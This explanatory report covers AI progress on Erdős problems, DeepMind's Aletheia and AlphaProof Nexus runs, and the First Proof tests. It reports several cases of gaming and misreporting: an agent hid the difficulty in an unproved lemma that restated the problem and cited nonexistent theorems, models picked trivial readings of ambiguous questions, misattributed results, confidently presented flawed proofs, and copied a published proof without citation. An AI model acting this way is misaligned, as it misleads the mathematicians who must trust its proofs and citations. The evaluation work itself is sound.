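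In December 2025 Barreto and Price started giving models batches of open problems. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. Price manually runs the generate-and-verify loop that Rethlas automates, using a fresh instance of the chatbot as the verifier.

For some problems the next step is a proof in Lean. Barreto used Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, which Achim, Best and colleagues (2025) present in *Aristotle* as a theorem prover at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aristotle tries to turn an informal argument into a Lean proof. The user then posts the result in the problem's thread, where others ask whether the formal statement is the question Erdős meant and search for earlier solutions. If the result passes these checks, somebody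 still has to turn it into a proof that people can read.

### Problem 728

Sothanaphan did that job for problem 728, the first Erdős problem that participants accepted as fully solved by AI without an earlier solution in the literature. The problem is to determine how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*! *b*! divides *n*! *k*!. Here *n*! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

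Read literally, the question has a trivial answer. If *a* = *n*, then *k* = *b*, the two products are identical, and *k* can be anything. A sensible version has to keep *a* and *b* below some fixed fraction of *n*. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The site's wording was vague at the time, and commenters decided that Barreto's version was only a partial result. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on. It produced an extended argument, and Aristotle completed a formal proof on 6 January.

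The theorem, as Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, states it, is that for any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂ there are infinitely many examples with

*C*₁ log *n* < *k* < *C*₂ log *n*,

where *a* and *b* both lie between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n* for any chosen ε below 1/2. So *k* can be as large a multiple of log *n* as one likes.

The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. The condition then becomes that the number of ways to choose *k* objects from *m* + *k* divides the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. Both numbers are binomial coefficients, and the divisibility can be checked one prime *p* at a time. By a theorem of Kummer, the number of times *p* divides the second coefficient equals the number of carries in adding *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, there are six ways to choose two objects from four. Adding 2 to itself produces one carry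 in base 2, one in base 3 and none in any larger prime base, and 6 = 2 × 3.

The proof therefore needs an *m* that produces many carries in every relevant base *p*, with none of the numbers *m* + 1, …, *m* + *k* divisible by an unusually high power of *p*. Primes above 2*k* cause no trouble. For smaller primes, a digit of at least *p*/2 always forces a carry, and at least a third of the possible digits are that large. The proof counts the values of *m* between *M* and 2*M* that fail for some prime. For large *M*, there are too few of them to fill the interval, so a suitable *m* exists.

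A commenter called KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none for this one. But the method was close to known work. In 2015, Carl Pomerance had studied similar divisibility questions by treating the digits of a number as if they were random. The new proof lets *k* grow with *n*, where Pomerance had kept it fixed, and handles a more complicated divisor. When commenters asked Pomerance, he replied that his argument should give a similar result with one extra lemma, then wrote a note that proved it. Within a week of the Lean proof, AI had also solved problems 729 and 401, which could both be solved by modifying the same argument.

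Tao described the solution as found "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. That fairly describes the problem-solving stage. There was some confusion over whether a person had supplied a mathematical observation for the second attempt, but Barreto said nobody had, and Tao vouched for the result. People did decide which question was worth answering, and in this case that led to a full result instead of a partial one. They also did most of the work of making the proof understandable, with help from AI. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof, and Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to extract a readable version from it. ChatGPT wrote much of the text, which Sothanaphan checked by hand. Sothanaphan is the only author of the paper, which credits the proof to the two AI systems,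 operated by Barreto.

### Problem 397 and other rediscoveries

Problem 397 went through the same procedure in the same month, with a less happy outcome. Let *B*(*n*) be the number of ways to choose *n* objects from 2*n*. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make a product of such numbers equal to another product of them, with every *n* different. Neel Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle formalized the proof in Lean, and Tao accepted it, as eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reported. The answer is no. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, a page in its library of formal statements, gives the formula: for any *a* ≥ 2, with *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1,

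*B*(*a*) *B*(2*a* + 2) *B*(*c*) = *B*(*a* + 1) *B*(2*a*) *B*(*c* + 1).

With *a* = 2 this becomes *B*(2) *B*(6) *B*(49) = *B*(3) *B*(4) *B*(50). A reader can check the general formula with school algebra, using the rule that *B*(*n* + 1) equals 2(2*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1) times *B*(*n*). The formula holds because, by this rule, *B*(*c* + 1)/*B*(*c*) and the ratio of the remaining terms both equal (4*a* + 1)(4*a* + 3)/(2*a* + 1)².

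The proof is correct, but its answer matches the solution to a problem from China's 2012 selection tests for its olympiad team. Somebody had also asked the question on MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians. Noam Elkies gave another construction there, although it is unclear whether it produces infinitely many solutions. Lean could not have revealed this earlier work because it does not record who proved a statement first. No one outside OpenAI can tell whether the model had seen the olympiad solution in training or derived the formula itself, but this makes little difference to mathematics because the result was not new either way.

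An "open" label on Bloom's site means roughly that nobody has yet found a published solution. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, used ChatGPT to look for such solutions. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that about 100 problems had since moved to "solved", mostly through literature searches. These searches are useful, but OpenAI researchers caused confusion when they announced that a model had "found" solutions, because it had found them in old papers rather than producing new ones.

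Barreto and Price made a similar but more innocent mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced a proof of problem 333 as the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone to search the literature more thoroughly.

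Sometimes the earlier work is harder to recognise. In January 2026 Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. Tao called the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A reader then noticed that the result follows from a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős combined with a theorem of Rogers. Nobody had connected the two in the decades since they were published, and the model's proof was new and quite different from the one they give.

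### What the wiki counts

Tao and others kept a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, sorting each contribution by how much of the work people did and by what the literature already contained. *From Solvers to Research* counted the entries in September 2026, after the maintainers had stopped updating the wiki, so its latest data were from 30 June.

| Category on the wiki | Problems |
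|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable literature found | 57 |
| AI alone, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on literature known beforehand | 37 |
| Significant human and AI contributions | 116 |
| AI literature search | 77 |
| Formalization of a proof or result | 184 |
| Rewriting | 9 |
| Computation | 3 |

"Alone" means that the wiki's editors judged the human involvement not to be significant. The first two rows give a rough idea of how common rediscovery is. AI worked alone on 81 problems for which nobody knew of comparable literature at the start, and people later found some for 24 of them, or about 30%. The share may rise if people find more old papers.

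The maintainers warned readers that the counts are not success rates. People report successes far more often than failures, and a problem may have stayed open because it was obscure rather than hard. *From Solvers to Research* adds that the categories overlap, that the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results, and that there is no list of the problems people tried. Tao described the overall picture in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

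Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tried to measure how often attempts fail, using a database that includes failures. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 the database showed a success rate of one to two percent. This rate is a better guide to what the models of that time could do than any list of solved problems. Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 Erdős problems with Aletheia, which a later section covers, also had a known number of attempts.

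### A Lean agent on 353 problems

A second Google DeepMind team ran the same agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had already written in Lean, rather than choosing among them (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file with a `sorry` in place of the proof. A language model edits the file, Lean returns any errors, and the model tries again. The full version can also send small goals to AlphaProof, an older system trained on olympiad-style problems, and it keeps a pool of partial proofs that other model instances rank by how promising they look.

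The agent proved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It stopped only after 3,000 rounds without a proof, so failures presumably cost at least as much as successes. If they cost the same, each solution cost about forty times more when the failures are included, or around $10,000.

One of the nine concerned problem 125. Let *A* be the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the whole numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether sums of one number from each set make up a positive proportion of the whole numbers, even at the scales where these sums are scarcest. The agent proved that they do not. Its proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 nearly coincide, so the gaps in the two sets line up at those scales.

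The agent had first proved a statement about a different kind of density, because the original wording did not specify which kind. After the team corrected the Lean statement, the agent solved it. Similarly, the agent solved the real-valued version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, but Green told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

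Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and they consider only four of those (26, 125, 152 and 846) unambiguously resolved. Problem 12 has a third part that is still open, the agent proved only a variant of problem 138, and problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density". Tsoukalas and colleagues marked the variants in their list, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to count statements or problems.

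When the agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved. Telling it not to do this did not help. It also cited nonexistent theorems as established results. A tired reader might have missed either error in an ordinary written proof, but Lean accepts neither. People still had a good deal to do. According to Aarhus University, Gergely Bérczi, a mathematician on the team, identified suitable problems, checked solutions and helped write the proofs in ordinary language.

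The team also tested the agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists number sequences and their properties. A model translated the conjectures into Lean, and the agent had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it could attempt the conjecture. The agent proved 44 conjectures (9%) that people then judged to be correctly formalized and previously unproved.

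Much of this soon became possible without a specialised system. A basic agent that alternates between a model and Lean also solved all nine Erdős statements, although it cost more on the hardest. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports an August test of general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved more than twice as many as DeepMind's best agent had in the original study three months earlier.

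### Whether these were easy leftovers

Bloom long objected to using his list as a benchmark. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure questions, forgotten until the site revived them, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. Problems 728 and 397 fit this description. So does a result by the Dartmouth student Grayzel about distances between points in the plane. The arrangement of points was already known, and earlier work had ruled out five of the six shapes it had to avoid. According to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026), AI helped to rule out the sixth.

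Problem 1196 fits it less well. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, as with the primes. The conjecture was that the largest possible sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over the members *a* of such a set tends to 1 as the smallest member grows, and several prominent mathematicians had failed to prove it. In April 2026 Price obtained a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The prompt forbade internet searches and presented the task as a test of creative proof-writing, and the model worked for 80 minutes, as a reader noted in pr337h4m's forum thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*.

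Earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability theory. The model worked with the original formulation, but Tao told Nature that its solution still implicitly connected whole numbers with probability. In May, Price and Barreto co-authored a paper on the result with specialists including Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that a team of agents later formalized the result in Lean with about $189 worth of model use.

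After that, the most important solutions came from companies. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture (problem 90). AI also solved problems 146 and 183. Adamczewski and Bloom describe all three as famous in their fields, with many earlier papers and partial results, and call their solution a watershed. Bloom's earlier objections make this assessment somewhat more credible.

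Bloom then chose the problems still open in August 2026 that he considered most interesting and difficult. He and Adamczewski turned them into 68 Lean statements and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model that finds a correct argument can still fail to formalize it.

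With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five was problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. In the best known examples, that fraction was about 0.22. The model disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. It also proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, that a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size.

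These problems were not leftovers, though much of what people solved with public models in the winter of 2025–26 was. Hard problems also remained hard for GPT-6 Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom ran 172 further attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and resolved none. Bloom has written informal explanations of the five solutions, which he regards as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers.

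## Aletheia and First Proof: tests with a known number of attempts

A list of solved Erdős problems is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. Two projects recorded both successes and failures. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems and tallied the outcomes. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions that they had already answered privately, and anyone could try an AI system on them. Newer models have surpassed the ones tested, but the counts are still useful for judging later claims.

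### How Aletheia works

Aletheia writes its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, not Lean. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that explores several ideas in parallel. Aletheia generates, verifies and revises a solution until its verifier accepts it. If it reaches a preset limit first, it returns no answer.

Aletheia leaves some questions unanswered, which Feng and colleagues value because it saves mathematicians' time. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. It therefore solved about half of the set.

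The agent can also search the web. Without search, the underlying model invented papers to support its proofs. After training with search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for results they do not contain. In one answer about the divisors of whole numbers, it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it. These errors are harder to catch than invented papers because a reader has to open the cited paper to find them.

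### 700 Erdős problems, stage by stage

From 2 to 9 December, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed these down, and specialists then examined those that remained. The graders could not give a clear verdict on 12 answers, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, they found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.

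Only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs, but they answered a different question, often a trivial one. When a problem's wording was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even where an expert would have seen at once that it was not the intended one. Lean proofs can also miss the intended question, but here no formal statement was involved.

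Only four of the 13 were new. Aletheia fully solved problems 652 and 1051 and answered one part each of problems 654 and 1040. For five others, it found a published solution. On Christmas morning, Barreto had announced a proof of one of these, problem 333, as new. For the remaining four, Aletheia produced its own proof, but people later found an earlier one.

| Stage | Problems | Share of all 700 | Share of the 200 graded | Share of the stage before |
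|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% | – | – |
| Answer returned | 212 | 30.3% | – | 30.3% |
| Clear verdict possible | 200 | 28.6% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Answers the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| New | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| New, and settles the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% |

A headline could truthfully report 31.5% or 0.6%. For a mathematician deciding whether to read an answer from Aletheia, the relevant figure is 6.5%. Someone giving it another "open" Erdős problem in the hope of a new result should expect a rate closer to 0.6%. "AI solves four open Erdős problems" is also true, but it gives no rate. The number of problems attempted also matters for OpenAI's October 2026 release, in which 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer,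 2026).

Even the 0.6% is uncertain. At least nine of the 700 problems, and presumably others, already had published solutions, so fewer than 700 were really open, but the exact number is unknown. The first graders prioritized speed over precision and may have rejected some correct answers. Both would make the true rate higher. But somebody may still find older solutions to the four problems counted as newly solved, and Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. The count of four is also debatable because the status of problem 935 is doubtful. *From Solvers to Research* divides the same 13 solutions into five new and eight old.

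Problem 1089 shows how hard it is to tell whether a result is new. Its answer appears in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by two mathematicians who seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. For each rediscovery, the team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not copied the published proof. But they cannot tell from the logs whether the model learned the idea in training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

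People had to check 53 returned answers for every new result. The Lean agent that later attempted 353 Erdős statements avoided most of this work because Lean automatically rejected its failed proofs.

Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think, without Aletheia's harness, on the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. Deep Think solved eight of them, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. This suggests that the harness helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because it leaves out any problem that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia could not.

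*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) treats the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks for the details: the tools, the expense, the amount of human supervision, the tasks, the success rate and the quality of the results. The 700-problem run supplied more of these details than any earlier list of solved problems.

### The eigenweights paper

Aletheia's most significant autonomous result came from a question in arithmetic geometry. In 1958 Friedrich Hirzebruch proved that certain integrals over a complicated symmetric space are proportional to the corresponding integrals over a simpler one. The constant of proportionality is essentially a value of an L-function, a function related to the Riemann zeta function. In *Arithmetic volumes of moduli stacks of Shtukas* (2026), Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang developed an arithmetic version, in which a differential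 operator acts on the L-function. Numbers called eigenweights determine the operator. The three had calculated some eigenweights but had no formula for all of them.

AI became involved almost by accident, because one family of eigenweights, whose values Feng, Yun and Zhang already knew, was a problem in an internal Google benchmark. No model could solve it at first. The models made progress with more computation, and eventually the one that had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad found the answer. The three mathematicians liked its proof better than their own and put it in their paper.

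The team then gave Aletheia the general problem in three prompts for three infinite families of symmetry groups (types A, C and D). For type A, the agent used a theorem of Atiyah and Bott that turns an integral over a symmetric space into a finite sum, with one term for each point that the symmetries leave fixed. It evaluated the sum with techniques from algebraic combinatorics that Feng, Yun and Zhang did not know well and had not thought to use. It then adapted the method to types C and D. Deep Think alone failed on all three prompts.

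Feng is the only author of the resulting paper, *Eigenweights for Arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality*. AI generated the mathematical argument, but people developed the theory, noticed what was missing from it and wrote the prompts. Feng wrote the final text and is accountable for it. The abstract of *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* describes the paper as "generated by AI without any human intervention", which is true only of the mathematical argument.

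Feng and colleagues rated the paper A2, autonomous and publishable. It answers several questions that specialists had left open, which is enough for publication in a sound research journal. A major advance would have to meet the standard of the top five journals. Feng and colleagues describe the autonomous results so far as short and elementary compared with typical human papers, and as relying more on technical skill or wide knowledge than on creativity. The eigenweights proof fits this description because it applies known tools from one field to a well-posed question in another. Tony Feng helped to raise the question, wrote up the answer and co-led the project that built the agent, so the rating is not independent.

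### Ten questions and a week

The Erdős run could not fully separate solving problems from finding old solutions. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to avoid this. Eleven mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas from larger projects. They had answered each with a proof of about five pages or less, and had never posted the answer online or presented it in a talk. They published the questions on 5 February 2026 with the answers encrypted, and released the answers on 13 February.

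Question 6 is one of the easier ones to state. Take a network of points and links, and a number ε between 0 and 1. Call a set *S* of points ε-light if, however one assigns a number *x*<sub>*i*</sub> to each point *i*,

Σ<sub>links inside *S*</sub> (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)² ≤ ε Σ<sub>all links</sub> (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)².

Is there a constant *c* > 0 such that every network with *n* points has an ε-light set of at least *c*ε*n* points, for every ε?

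The rules required the AI to produce the proof by itself. People could not contribute mathematical ideas or content, or help it isolate the core of the problem. But participants ran their own systems, and nobody checked that they followed the rules. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues declined to call the exercise a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and there was no grading scheme. They also stressed that it tested only the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has found the right question.

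They had tried about 20 candidate questions on the models of the time and kept a question only if no model had found an existing answer. With one attempt at each question, the best public models struggled with many of the final ten. According to The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs of all ten, but expert reviewers found only two to be correct.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted

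OpenAI ran an internal model that was still in training. At first it solved only problems 9 and 10, but it solved more as training continued. OpenAI initially thought six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then withdrew its claim for problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the other five a high chance of being correct.

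Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models and sent the answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) counts six problems as solved.

| Problem | OpenAI | Aletheia, version A | Aletheia, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no claim | no answer | no answer |
| 2 | claim withdrawn | correct | correct |
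| 3 | no claim | no answer | no answer |
| 4 | probably correct | no answer | no answer |
| 5 | probably correct | correct | misread the question |
| 6 | probably correct | no answer | no answer |
| 7 | no claim | flawed | correct |
| 8 | no claim | inadequate | correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | probably correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | probably correct | correct | correct |

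Both teams tried to keep human mathematical ideas out, but they differed in what else people did. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. After experts had read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of "a few attempts". OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. Suggesting which failed strategy to retry is arguably mathematical input, because it takes expertise to recognise which ones are promising.

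Aletheia's team gave the agent the questions unchanged and did not interact with it while it worked. Deep Think then checked and formatted each solution, using a prompt fixed in advance. People intervened only at the end, when they chose which version's answer to count for each problem. Feng, Jung and colleagues concede that this choice drew on their expertise, and that selecting among many attempts can give a huge advantage.

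Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 51% for two runs and 83% for five. A team with an expert who can recognise the correct proof can report the 83%, but a user without such an expert is left with five conflicting answers. Real runs are not independent, so the gain from repeated runs is usually smaller. Aletheia's two versions solved four and five problems separately, and six between them. OpenAI did not say how many attempts "a few" was, so nobody can correct its score of five in the same way.

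When answers are counted instead of problems, experts accepted nine of Aletheia's 12. This rate was much higher than in December, when only 63 of 200 answers were even technically correct. The models and the harness had improved, but the tasks also differed, because every First Proof question had a known short answer.

The experts disagreed only about problem 8, a question in symplectic geometry about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. Three outside specialists accepted version B's proof before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then expressed reservations, so the team asked more people. In the end, three of four specialists and two of three mathematicians from neighbouring fields accepted it. None of the seven claimed to have found an error. They agreed that two steps were sketchy but disagreed about whether a proof with such gaps is "publishable after minor revisions", the team's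 definition of correct. Under a stricter definition, Aletheia would have solved five problems.

Problem 7 had appeared as an open question in a 2023 book by Shmuel Weinberger, one of the organisers, and Aletheia used far more computation on it than on its earlier problems. Version A's proof assumed that a space must have an even Euler characteristic (a basic number describing its shape) if it has a symmetry of order two that moves every point. That requires a finiteness condition, which the proof did not establish. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error "highly concealed" and warns that harmless features of the proof can easily distract an AI checker. Before testing whether its own checker could find the real error, the team behind the paper removed the second half of the proof and spelled out an assumption that experts take for granted.

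### The second round

The organisers ran the tests themselves for the next ten problems. They accepted only systems based on public models and gave each one attempt of up to 24 hours with no human input (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reported that the rule about public models excluded Aletheia. Thirty specialists graded the answers in June without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections that a referee would trust a competent mathematician to make without a second review.

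The proofs could now be up to eight pages long. In a preliminary test with a 30-minute limit, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the ten problems.

ProofCouncil, a harness that mostly uses GPT-5.5 Pro, produced passing solutions to six problems. Its team is based mainly at ETH Zürich and includes Liam Price, the amateur who obtained the proof of Erdős problem 1196. GPT-5.5 Pro by itself produced five passing solutions, as did a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles. A Princeton harness based on Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one, in a run that technical faults had partly corrupted. Altogether, 17 of 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems.

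ProofCouncil's score also depends on whether one counts problem 6, for which it returned nothing because OpenAI's servers kept failing. Its base model solved that problem on its own, so the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, therefore gave the best score as "six or seven".

The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four or five months of serious effort into the work behind problem 6, yet two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work as a postdoc, and all four systems failed. The systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published ones, so resemblance may be a better guide. According to 王, Lauren Williams, one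 of the organisers, thought that the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature, not necessarily harder.

Problem 2 was a variant of Richard Schwartz's recently published theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's version followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels in the argument, and never cited it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human submission for this. ProofCouncil's proof still passed because, under the rules, poor citation could not lower the grade of a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions".

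Other answers were more original. On problem 5, about an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil took a different route from the human solution and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless. Problem 3 concerns non-negative weights that add up to 1, each kept with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the kept weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The contributors had proved that every *p* up to 10<sup>−46</sup> works. ProofCouncil proved that *p* = 1/*k* works, as does *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6, and that every *p* between 1/3 and 1 fails except 1/2. Both answers are incomplete, and they cover different values of *p*. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer.

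The failures were often hard to spot. Many solutions gave meticulous detail on routine steps and passed quickly over the difficult one. On problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem that was essentially equivalent to the problem. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

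### The third round and newer models

The organisers ran a third set of ten problems in October 2026, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. This time a wrong answer could score below zero, so returning nothing could score higher than returning a wrong answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct.

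| Round | System | Main base model | Correct out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | no harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Princeton harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | no harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | – |
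| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

Between them, the systems solved all ten problems. ProofCouncil solved two more than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost about $210 per correct answer, compared with about $5 for the model. A harness can also make results worse. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra too, but solved three fewer problems than the model did alone. Siege submitted only five answers, and three were correct. A user with little time to check proofs might reasonably care more that 60% of its answers were correct than that it solved only 30% of the problems.

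Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The referees found major errors in all of its solutions and judged it generally weaker than the ten-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Citation had improved but was still poor. First Proof (2026) reported that the referees considered the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

The press release also credits ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than in June, but the graded results show an improvement of three. The press release's figure implies a June score of seven, which presumably includes the problem ProofCouncil lost to server failures. The rounds used different problems and different page limits, and with only ten problems, a change of two or three could be partly luck.

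Nine out of ten also cannot be taken as a success rate for open problems, because every First Proof question had a proof of at most 12 pages that somebody had already found, whereas an open conjecture may be false or have no short proof. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures, which avoids selecting for problems with known answers. The choice of problems makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems, but a pre-release version, with one attempt at each, resolved only two of the 68 Lean statements chosen by Adamczewski and Bloom.

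## The unit distance and exponential time refutations: arguments found without human input

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that Erdős had made 80 years earlier. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that many results in computer science depend on. In both cases a model found the argument, and people then had to check it, simplify it and work out which of its ideas were new.

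### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. An 8-by-8 grid with spacing 1 has 64 points and 112 pairs at distance 1. The same grid has 168 pairs that are a chess knight's move apart, which is a distance of √5, so shrinking it by a factor of √5 gives 168 unit distances.

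Larger grids allow larger gains. A point far from the edges has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 8 at distance √5 and 16 at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). Erdős chose distances whose squares have a great many such representations, and obtained about

*n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup>

pairs for some constant *C*. Since log log *n* grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In precise terms, for every fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs is below *n*<sup>1 + ε</sup> once *n* is large enough. The best upper bound that anyone has proved, a constant times *n*<sup>4/3</sup>, dates from 1984.

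The unit distance conjecture is false. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a proof by its model that, for some fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many *n*, there are *n* points with at least *n*<sup>1 + ε</sup> unit distances.

### How number fields beat the grid

The construction starts from Erdős's grid. A grid point with coordinates *a* and *b* corresponds to the complex number *a* + *bi*, called a Gaussian integer. Among these numbers, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The ratio of the two factors is (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has absolute value 1, so adding it to any point gives another point one unit away. Other primes supply more unit steps but require a finer grid, which has more points. The best trade-off gives Erdős's bound.

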